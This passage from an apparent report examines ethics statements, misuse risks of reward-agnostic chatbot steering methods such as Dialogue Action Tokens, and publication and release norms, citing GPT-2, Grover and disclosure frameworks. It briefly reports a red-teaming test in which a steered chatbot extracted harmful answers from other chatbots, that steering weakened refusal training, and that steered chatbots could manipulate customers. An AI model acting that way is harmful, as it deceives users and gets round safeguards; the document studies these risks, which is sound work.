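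Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found a similar pattern. About 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, while 6% discussed effects on the media, mostly fake news and deepfakes. Some authors described only benefits, and a few said their work could have no negative effects. Others described the benefits at length and added a warning at the end. One statement ended with the warning that any reinforcement-learning method might be put to military use and "our work is no exception".

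Researchers who described their work as theoretical disagreed about its consequences. In 9% of the sample, they argued that it had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, they acknowledged that it was theoretical but said it might have indirect consequences, or described some. A conference that wanted consistent answers would have had to tell authors how far ahead to look.

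The statements most relevant to a reward-agnostic method discuss generality and ease of use. In 46 of the 300 statements, authors wrote about how widely their methods applied, usually as a benefit. Hu and colleagues, however, wrote that extending existing algorithms to more applications also raised a "serious concern of privacy". In 17 statements, authors wrote that their work would make a technology available to more people. Hong and colleagues, who had made it easier to create images, added that this could "lower the technical entry barrier to misusers".

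### What researchers do about misuse

Ethics statements show what authors are willing to publish, which may differ from what they think. Kaffee and colleagues therefore surveyed language researchers anonymously online in the spring of 2022. About 77% said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, respondents most commonly answered that they did nothing (31.8%) or that they chose research tasks that seemed unlikely to lead to harm (22.7%). Others wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work or restricted access to it.

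Only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey completed it, so the 46% represents 22 people and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The percentages for preventive steps do not match whole numbers of people out of 48, so they are probably based on fewer answers. Almost all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. Not everyone who finished was sympathetic (one wrote "Please don't ruin science"), but Kaffee and colleagues suspect that people who care about misuse were more likely to finish. If so, the field as a whole may be less concerned than the survey suggests.

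The respondents readily named harms, including manipulation, oppression, surveillance and crime. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the vulnerability to misuse of dialogue systems at 3.8 and of machine learning for language, the category that would include many general methods, at 3.2. The text-generation researchers whom van Miltenburg surveyed in 2025 also readily named misuses, such as scams and disinformation. The main gap seems to be between recognising a danger and acting on it.

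Part of the reason may be that researchers get little help. Only 37.5% of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse. Many had access to an ethics board, but such boards seldom consider how readers might misuse the work. Respondents also tended to consider misuse when choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, when it is often clearer what the work can do.

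Kaffee and colleagues responded with a checklist of eight questions, which they hoped conferences would add to their own:

| | Question, in brief |
|---|---|
| C1 | Have you explained the intended use of what you created? |
| C2 | Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? |
| C3 | Could it have a military application? |
| C4 | Could it harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups? |
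| C5 | Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation? |
| C6 | Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? |
| C7 | Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse? |
| C8 | Did an ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? |

For a reward-agnostic method, the answer to C2, C3, C4 and C5 is always "yes", because an organisation can choose a reward for any of these purposes. The answers would be the same whether the method made manipulation slightly cheaper or ten times more effective. Authors would learn more from the checklist if it included a question about how much the work adds to what people can already do in each area.

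The checklist also has no question about crime, which Kaffee and colleagues left out because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions would cover it. Fraud is probably the most obvious misuse of a chatbot that can pursue a goal, but authors would have to consider it under the questions about manipulation or oppression. Still, the checklist would make it hard to overlook misuse altogether, and Kaffee and colleagues present it only as a starting point for researchers new to the subject.

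### A close reading of two statements

The ethics discussion in the DAT paper has eight sentences and about 180 words, close to the average of 7.9 sentences and 184 words for 2020 statements whose authors did not opt out. Li and colleagues hope that their method will improve people's experience of AI, but recognise that it "may have harmful applications as well". Their main response is to report a red-teaming test, in which steering made a chatbot considerably better at obtaining harmful answers from other chatbots. They recommend further research into this danger and suggest that DAT might also help to defend against it.

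This is more than most authors offer, because a test can reveal something its authors did not know. It gave chatbot developers a reason to check how their models hold up over several exchanges. The hope for a defence has less support, since the researchers trained only the attacking side and left the defending side to later work.

But the victim in the test is a chatbot, so the result does not show how well a steered chatbot would manipulate a person, which is the misuse many readers would think of first. The ethics discussion does not mention fraud, high-pressure selling or propaganda. Someone who read only these eight sentences might conclude that DAT mainly endangers other AI systems.

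Half of the discussion is about benefits. Li and colleagues argue that people will find it natural to ask an AI system for an outcome rather than specify each step, and that this may help users to "stay in control". This is plausible when the person who sets the goal is also the one talking to the system, such as a student who asks for help with fractions. In a shop, though, the owner sets the goal and the customer has the conversation, so giving the owner better control may leave the customer with less.

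Other parts of the paper give facts that would help someone assess the risk, such as how little time the training takes and how hard it is to create a good reward. The ethics discussion could have used these facts to explain who could misuse the method, and added that nobody had yet tested it on people.

The 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI came closer to this. It observed that each step from written prompts to RLHF to its own method made it easier to train a model to behave as its creators intended, and so easier to train "pernicious systems". One part of the method, it added, might be especially accessible because it did not need reinforcement learning. The paper also warned that developers who relied less on human feedback might release systems that people had not tested thoroughly.

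This statement compares the new method with older ones and identifies a group who would gain from it, people who can train a model on examples but cannot manage reinforcement learning. It does not estimate how many such people there are or how much harm they might do. It also does not explain why the authors thought the work was worth publishing despite the danger, so readers have to infer that the authors expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

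### Which remarks could change a decision to publish?

One way to judge a remark in an ethics statement is to ask whether the researchers would have acted differently if it had been false. Many common remarks fail this test. The warning that any reinforcement-learning method might have military uses applies to the whole field, so it gives no reason to treat any one paper differently. A call for more research is compatible with every decision. A list of benefits could matter, but only if the researchers compare them with the harms.

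| Remark | Example | What it would need in order to affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The question does not apply | "Not applicable" | A reason why no harmful use is foreseeable |
| Any such method can be misused | Reinforcement learning and the military | An estimate of what this method adds |
| Misusers can do this already | Biggs and colleagues | A comparison with the existing tools |
| This makes misuse easier for a certain group | Constitutional AI | An idea of the group's size and the likely damage |
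| We tested a misuse | DAT's red-teaming | A test of the most likely or most serious misuse |
| The method may also help defenders | DAT | A defence that somebody has built and tried |

The claim that misusers already have what they need is potentially the most important, because it concerns the harm that publication adds. Biggs and colleagues, whose statement Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, wrote that their method improved existing capabilities without introducing a radically new one. They concluded that it was unlikely to assist the misuse of a technology "already available to anyone". But improving an existing capability can still matter a great deal. For example, few people will run a scam that costs more than it earns until someone makes it cheaper. Researchers who rely on this argument should therefore say how much cheaper or more effective their method is, which they have often already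 measured for the main part of the paper.

Researchers who publish a steering method might also argue that the chatbot's existing training protects against misuse. Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences, which teaches them to refuse many harmful requests. If this training still worked under steering, someone trying to generate a scam would get a refusal.

Williams and colleagues' training on users' approval and the steering in *DIAL* both weakened the protection from earlier training, so the evidence is against relying on it.

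Refusals would also do little against ordinary manipulation. A chatbot may decline to explain how to make a bomb, but most developers wouldn't train it to refuse to write "the offer ends tonight". Preference training may still stop careless users, so authors can reasonably mention it, but they should first check that it still works after their own method is applied.

A test of misuse is valuable when a bad result would lead the authors to change something. The red-teaming in the DAT paper succeeded, and Li and colleagues published the paper with a link to their code on its first page. That may have been right, since developers needed to know about the weakness. However, Li and colleagues do not say in their ethics discussion what result, if any, would have persuaded them to hold something back. Authors could make such a test more informative by deciding this before they run it.

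### Are the statements only a formality?

Critics have good reason to call many statements perfunctory, and very short ones may even make ethics look trivial. In 2020, Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Respondents described the statement as a burden, and according to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it and almost half less than one. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that although NeurIPS made the statement compulsory, it set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum.

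Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may also avoid discussing the most serious risks, preferring minor ones that do not threaten their own interests or their employers'. About 38% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. A researcher whose company earns money by keeping people online might hesitate to write that a new method could do this against users' interests.

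Defenders of the requirement can reply that 2020 was the first attempt, with little guidance and few examples to follow. Even so, 90% of authors wrote something about the impact of their work. Some of the researchers in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey thought that reflecting was the most valuable part, and 16% sought outside help. Statements can also be used to study what a field overlooks. The 2020 collection makes it easier to show that machine-learning researchers wrote much more about bias than about malicious use.

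Both sides may be right, because they expect different things from a statement. The requirement probably had some success in making researchers think about society for an hour, though nobody compared them with a similar group who did not have to write a statement. There is less reason to believe that it changed what they released. Both large studies analysed the finished statements, which cannot show whether writing one led a researcher to abandon a project or withhold code.

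Ethics statements also come late, since authors usually write them after they have finished the work and want to publish it. Kaffee and colleagues describe an alternative that Michael Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a board considers a project's effects on society when researchers submit the proposal. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals. Changing a plan is easier than giving up a completed paper, but a board that meets so early may not know what the method will be able to do.

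Conferences could also get more useful statements by asking more precise questions. NeurIPS currently asks about safeguards for models and data but not for methods, and ICML allows a sentence that fits almost any paper. Either conference could ask researchers presenting a general method to name the most harmful use they can foresee, say who could carry it out only with the published material, and explain how this affected what they released. Researchers who had developed a better way to steer chatbots would then have to discuss chatbots that deceive people, while anyone with nothing to report could answer in a line.

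## What can be held back, and does holding back work?

Researchers who foresee serious misuse of their method can release part of the work, release it later, or give it only to certain people. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) groups these options under content, timing and distribution. The paper mainly covers programs that generate realistic text, images, voices and video, but the same options exist for a method that steers chatbots.

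### What each kind of release gives away

| What the researchers release | What a misuser gains | What a defender gains | What someone checking the result can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result only | Evidence that the idea is worth trying | A warning without details | Judge whether the claim is plausible |
| A paper | Enough for a skilled engineer to rebuild the method | An explanation of how it works | Rebuild it, without knowing whether a failure is due to a missing detail |
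| The code | A working method that needs only a reward | Realistic examples for tests and detectors | Repeat the training and look for errors |
| A trained component | One ready-made behaviour for one model | A specimen to study | Repeat the final test without the training |
| A reward model | A goal that works with many training methods | A way to score suspicious conversations | Compare its scores with people's judgements |
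| An easy tool | The whole method, without technical skill | A quick test for charities and regulators | Try examples, but learn little about why it works |

The table lists releases roughly from least to most open, but the danger does not rise steadily with each row. A component trained for tutoring would help a swindler less than the code would, because its goal is built in. Outsiders could still use it to repeat the final test, so researchers can sometimes let others check a result without releasing the means of training.

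Ovadya and Whittlestone describe who benefits from each kind of material. News that something is possible is an "attention hazard", because it helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve them. Code and other detailed information are a "data hazard", because they help people who have some technical ability but lack first-rate researchers. Ready-to-use software is a "product hazard", because it helps people with little skill and people who would not otherwise have made the effort.

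A researcher might withhold ideas for harmful uses, but conferences ask authors to describe possible misuses. For steering methods, this conflict is usually mild. Everyone already knows that a chatbot might be used to sell worthless insurance, so mentioning it reveals nothing new. The conflict would be more serious for a tested reward that trains a chatbot to talk customers past a bank's fraud warning, because publishing it could help someone commit fraud.

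A misuser who knows about a method may not keep using it. Ovadya and Whittlestone also ask how easily someone can modify the technology for harm, whether it fits into an existing operation, and whether misusers can tell that it pays. A reward-agnostic method is open to misuse on all three counts. Someone can change its purpose by supplying a new reward. A dishonest call centre already has scripts and customers, and its operators can tell from their takings whether the chatbot works.

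A researcher who starts with a limited release can release more later, but can't take anything back. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet". It is a good reason to start cautiously when the danger is unclear, provided caution has some effect. They list several reasons why it may not. Two harmless pieces of research can combine into a harmful one, and Dialogue Action Tokens (DAT) came about in roughly this way, by combining prefix tuning with an algorithm for simulated robots. Progress may come in steps too small for anyone to say which one was dangerous. Other groups may publish regardless. And in some fields the research goal is itself dangerous, since a program that converses convincingly can manipulate people as well as support them.

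### GPT-2 and Grover

The best-known attempt to hold back a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger three because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It called this approach a staged release, and published the next two versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

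*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the nine months to give four outside research groups early access, after long negotiations over legal terms, to study matters such as detection, bias and use by extremists. Its staff also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no one doing it, and those discussing it showed little technical understanding. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning had itself drawn attention to the possibility of misuse.

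Many researchers disliked the decision to withhold the model. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that one critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding it was either futile or a way to attract publicity.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before published their own version of it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They argued that many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. For anyone able to run a model of that size, the delay therefore lasted about six months instead of nine.

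Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made a different choice in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, promising to release a copy of the model on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy decided against releasing it after talking to researchers, but this could not keep the model private once another group had decided to publish, a small example of the unilateralist's curse.

The Brown students had built on the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator and detector. Its developers had published the code and the smaller versions in June 2019, so one laboratory's release helped others copy the model OpenAI had withheld. Rowan Zellers, one of the developers, explained in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build a bigger one, and that defenders needed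 a strong generator to study. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had found in *Grover* that the model was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy.

Zellers also argued that Grover was not very dangerous because it was hard to control. Propaganda has to stay on message, and a person would have had to direct the model constantly. This argument was sensible in 2019, but a steering method published later can undermine an earlier decision to release a model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

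Grover's developers also held back their largest version at first, giving it only to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams received it. Zellers admitted that checking applicants took a lot of time and that the developers had made up their own rules. In September they dropped the checks. By then several other large language models were public, and *Code for Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) explains that the developers saw "little harm" in a full release.

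OpenAI drew mixed conclusions from its staged release of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues reported little sign of misuse and hoped the delay had given researchers and the public time to adapt. They expected a staged release to affect mainly misusers with low or moderate skills. They also wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate it from what OpenAI had already published.

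The absence of visible misuse does not show whether the delay worked, since GPT-2 may never have been much use to anyone with bad intentions. Public forums also contain little information about organised criminals or governments, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Later writers have mostly treated the episode as a trial run. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as an attempt to buy time, and proposes that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model, because auditors chosen by the developer might keep quiet about faults for fear of losing their access. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-author of OpenAI's report, looked back on the risks people had imagined and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He added that governments rarely give up powers once they have them (quoted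 in Willison, 2024).

Openness also brought unplanned benefits. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the Brown students assembled a substitute from web pages. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

The GPT-2 case has limited bearing on steering methods, because OpenAI withheld something that was expensive to make. Even that protection fades as training costs fall. By 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). A DAT planner is quick and cheap to train, so withholding the trained planner while publishing the code would delay hardly anyone.

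### Rules for deciding what to withhold

In 2019 each laboratory made up its own rules for release. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted the field to share this work, as in biology, where specialist bodies set safety levels for handling dangerous microbes. Experts in misuse could assess a project at its authors' request. A common vetting system could replace authors' own web searches for the names of people who request a model.

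The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, took up the question after two years of consultations. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
- They should make it normal to discuss harmful consequences.
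- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project.
- Leaders should praise researchers who point out harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with consequences.
- They should also set up a separate review for papers that carry more risk.

These measures would help researchers notice a danger in time to change their plans, but they don't specify what to withhold from a risky paper. The Partnership on AI suggests that a greater contribution brings a greater responsibility to consider its impact, so a new general technique would deserve more thought than a small improvement on a benchmark.

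Researchers seem to accept review more readily than secrecy. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. About 59% agreed (20% strongly, 39% somewhat) that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication. But 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model.

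The surveyed researchers were least willing to withhold the description of a method. That preference suits research whose danger lies in the finished model, but when a method can optimise any reward, its description is what a skilled misuser needs most. The survey is limited, since only 17% of those invited took part. They answered in September and October 2019, during the argument over GPT-2, and opinions may have changed since.

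Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later set out a wider range of options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access to an AI system:

1. Nobody outside the developer can use it.
2. The developer releases it in stages.
3. People can use it through a website or app that the developer runs.
4. Programmers can connect their own software to it, and sometimes adjust it, while it stays on the developer's servers.
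5. People can download the model, but not everything used to make it.
6. Everything is public, including the training data and code.

Opening up a system makes it easier for outsiders to study but harder to control. Solaiman found that large companies had tended to close their most powerful language models since GPT-2, while organisations founded to promote openness released theirs in full. Solaiman's levels of openness describe access to a system, so they apply to a steering method only after someone has used it to build a chatbot. Solaiman treats papers and training code separately, as material for replication, and warns that people can adapt them for harmful purposes.

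*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) comes closer to what the developers of a method need. It separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. Drug companies, for example, publish their trial protocols and the side effects they observed, but not how to synthesise the drug. The paper proposes four levels of disclosure, and the right-hand column applies them to a steering method.

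| Level | What researchers release | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, tests and results | The whole method, with its training code |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would add to someone's capability | The paper and test conversations, without the reward used in an attack |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | Training code for researchers who accept certain terms |
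| L3: delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, the material later | Notice of an attack, with details once developers have responded |

Evidence can be useful even to readers who lack the means to reproduce it. For example, readers of the DAT paper don't need the training code to see that the two roommates in its sample conversation never reached a deal. Readers could find many such cases if authors published all their test conversations with the judge's scores.

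It is harder to separate evidence from instructions with a method than with a drug. Readers have to know what the planner does before they can believe it caused the higher scores, and once they know that, they can start to build one. Evidence that an unusual combination of techniques works also helps a misuser decide whether to try it.

Navaie also proposes that a committee decide whether to restrict disclosure, with members including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would sign a form describing the threat, its likely harm, any way of reducing it, the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering. They could not approve a restriction if any part of the form were missing. A public log would name them, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. Navaie designed these rules for research that makes claims about AI safety, so they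 would not cover a paper on better conversation unless its authors chose to adopt them. For a small university group, finding the committee might be more work than writing the ethics statement.

### Access controls for models and ideas

AI companies now restrict access to some of their strongest models while selling safer versions of them to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes in response to harmless requests.

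Later versions kept the division. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. When version 5.2 came out in November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

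Anthropic can do this because its models run on computers it controls. Customers have to go through the company for every answer, so it can refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern, tighten a safeguard quickly or close an account. Someone who has read a paper can use the idea without contacting its authors, who can't see what the reader does with it or take it back if they change their minds.

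Downloadable files, like ideas, are harder to control than hosted models. Solaiman considers gating them unreliable because researchers share files within their circles and the developer can't watch them all. In 2022, Stability AI launched a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman still thinks gating is a useful obstacle to sharing.

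A company could offer a steering method as a hosted service, training a planner for each reward a customer submits and keeping the planner on its own servers. It could reject a reward that plainly served fraud, but an honest shop and a swindler could both submit "completed sales", so the company would also have to monitor the conversations. These safeguards would protect people only while the method was secret, because once a paper described it, swindlers could run it themselves on an open-weight model.

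Restricting access to models does, however, limit what people can do with published methods. DAT needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a model whose weights are closed. Releasing the weights lets them apply every published method of this kind to that model.

Governments also have to deal with the difference between models and ideas. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent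 misuse.

The exemption is realistic, because export controls cannot stop the spread of a paper that is already online. It also means that a steering method published with its code would escape the controls, however useful it was for misuse. The exemption may even encourage researchers to publish quickly, before an official adds their technology to the control list.

### The case against holding back

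Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supports stricter rules for publishing AI research but describes several ways they could do harm.

One risk is gatekeeping, because whoever decides which research is too dangerous can also exclude people. The institute fears that newcomers and marginalised researchers would suffer most, since reviewers could exaggerate the harm their work might do. It proposes that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, and let authors appeal. The list would expose unfair decisions, but it would also show misusers which papers to look for. Navaie's log avoids most of this problem by recording only the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of those who made it.

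Outright rejection on ethical grounds seems to have been rare so far. NeurIPS accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, rejected four on ethical grounds. A developer's power to choose who gets early access may matter more, since the developer can use it without publishing any reasons.

Developers can also use safety as a pretext. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that if research reveals a fault in a product, those with money in the product could suppress the finding and call it responsible release. A company that finds a much better way to train sales chatbots could declare its steering method too dangerous to publish, and then use it on its own customers. Competitors and independent swindlers would not have the method, but customers would be no safer from the company, and outside researchers could not study what the method was doing to customers.

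Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that established procedures could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. This is plausible if outsiders take part in each decision to withhold and the decision expires unless renewed. Such procedures would not help with a company that never mentions its method, because companies routinely keep commercial secrets and nobody asks them to justify not publishing.

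The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also considers whether strict rules would create a "black market" in which risky work circulates without criticism from other experts. It thinks this is unlikely because researchers need respected journals and conferences to advance their careers. This argument is weaker than it sounds in AI, since the Brown students announced their model in a blog post and people downloaded it without waiting for a conference to approve it.

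Restricting release also makes results harder to check. AI research already has a reproducibility problem, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names missing code and data as an important cause. The institute expects stricter norms to help by encouraging rigour. That may be true of rules that demand more documentation, but rules that lead authors to withhold code would make the problem worse.

It is unclear how much checking would be lost if code were withheld, because few people check. In a pilot study, Navaie looked for independent verification of the main claim in ten alignment papers and found none. This suggests that independent checks are uncommon, though ten papers coded by one person are too few for a precise estimate. Withholding code still matters because it makes such checks even rarer, and a check that happens once in twenty papers can correct an error that everyone else would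 have built on.

Vetted access can preserve some of this benefit, but it makes more work for a paper's authors. OpenAI negotiated its agreements one by one, and Grover's developers checked more than 30 teams by hand. Well-connected applicants are also the easiest to approve, so a graduate student at an unknown university may be the least likely to get the files, even with the best reason to test a claim.

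### What Dialogue Action Tokens could have withheld

Li and colleagues released their code with the DAT paper. A more cautious release could have left out several things, and each omission would have slowed different people.

| Part withheld | Whom this would have slowed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the result | Most misusers, until someone worked out the method | Nobody could have checked or improved it |
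| The training code | People who can run a program but not rebuild it | Other researchers would have had to rebuild it before testing it |
| The trained planner | Hardly anyone who had the code | Checkers would have had to repeat the training |
| The details of the attack on other chatbots | People who want to extract harmful answers | Developers would have had less to work with, unless the authors told them privately |
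| A sales reward or one-command tool | Misusers without technical skills | None for the paper's scientific claims |

Publishing only the result would hardly have been practical. Any announcement informative enough to interest other scientists would have given an experienced engineer a good start on reproducing the technique, and conferences such as NeurIPS expect a fuller description.

The hardest decision is whether to release the code. Withholding it would have slowed only people who wanted to misuse the method and could not write their own version, and AI agents have since made writing one easier.

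However, independent tests are also valuable, such as the one Yu and colleagues later ran on a newer model. These tests take longer when testers have to rebuild the method from its paper, and they are less convincing because the inventors can blame a poor result on the copy. Li and colleagues could have released a trained planner with the test program and shared the training code only with researchers who asked. Outsiders could then have confirmed the scores, but not that the training worked with other rewards, which is what makes the method interesting.

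A delay would have been easiest to justify for the red-teaming, because the developers of the target chatbots could have used the time. Li and colleagues could have sent them the details first and published them after a fixed period, as computer security researchers often do. The drawback would have been a short wait for one part of the paper.

Delaying release helps less against manipulation, because developers cannot update their customers the way they update software. A delay would have been worthwhile only if someone had used the time. OpenAI used its nine-month delay to study detection, bias and likely misusers. Li and colleagues could have used a similar delay to test whether a steered chatbot persuades real people better than one given a good written instruction. Their experiments used simulated characters, so they could not answer that question.
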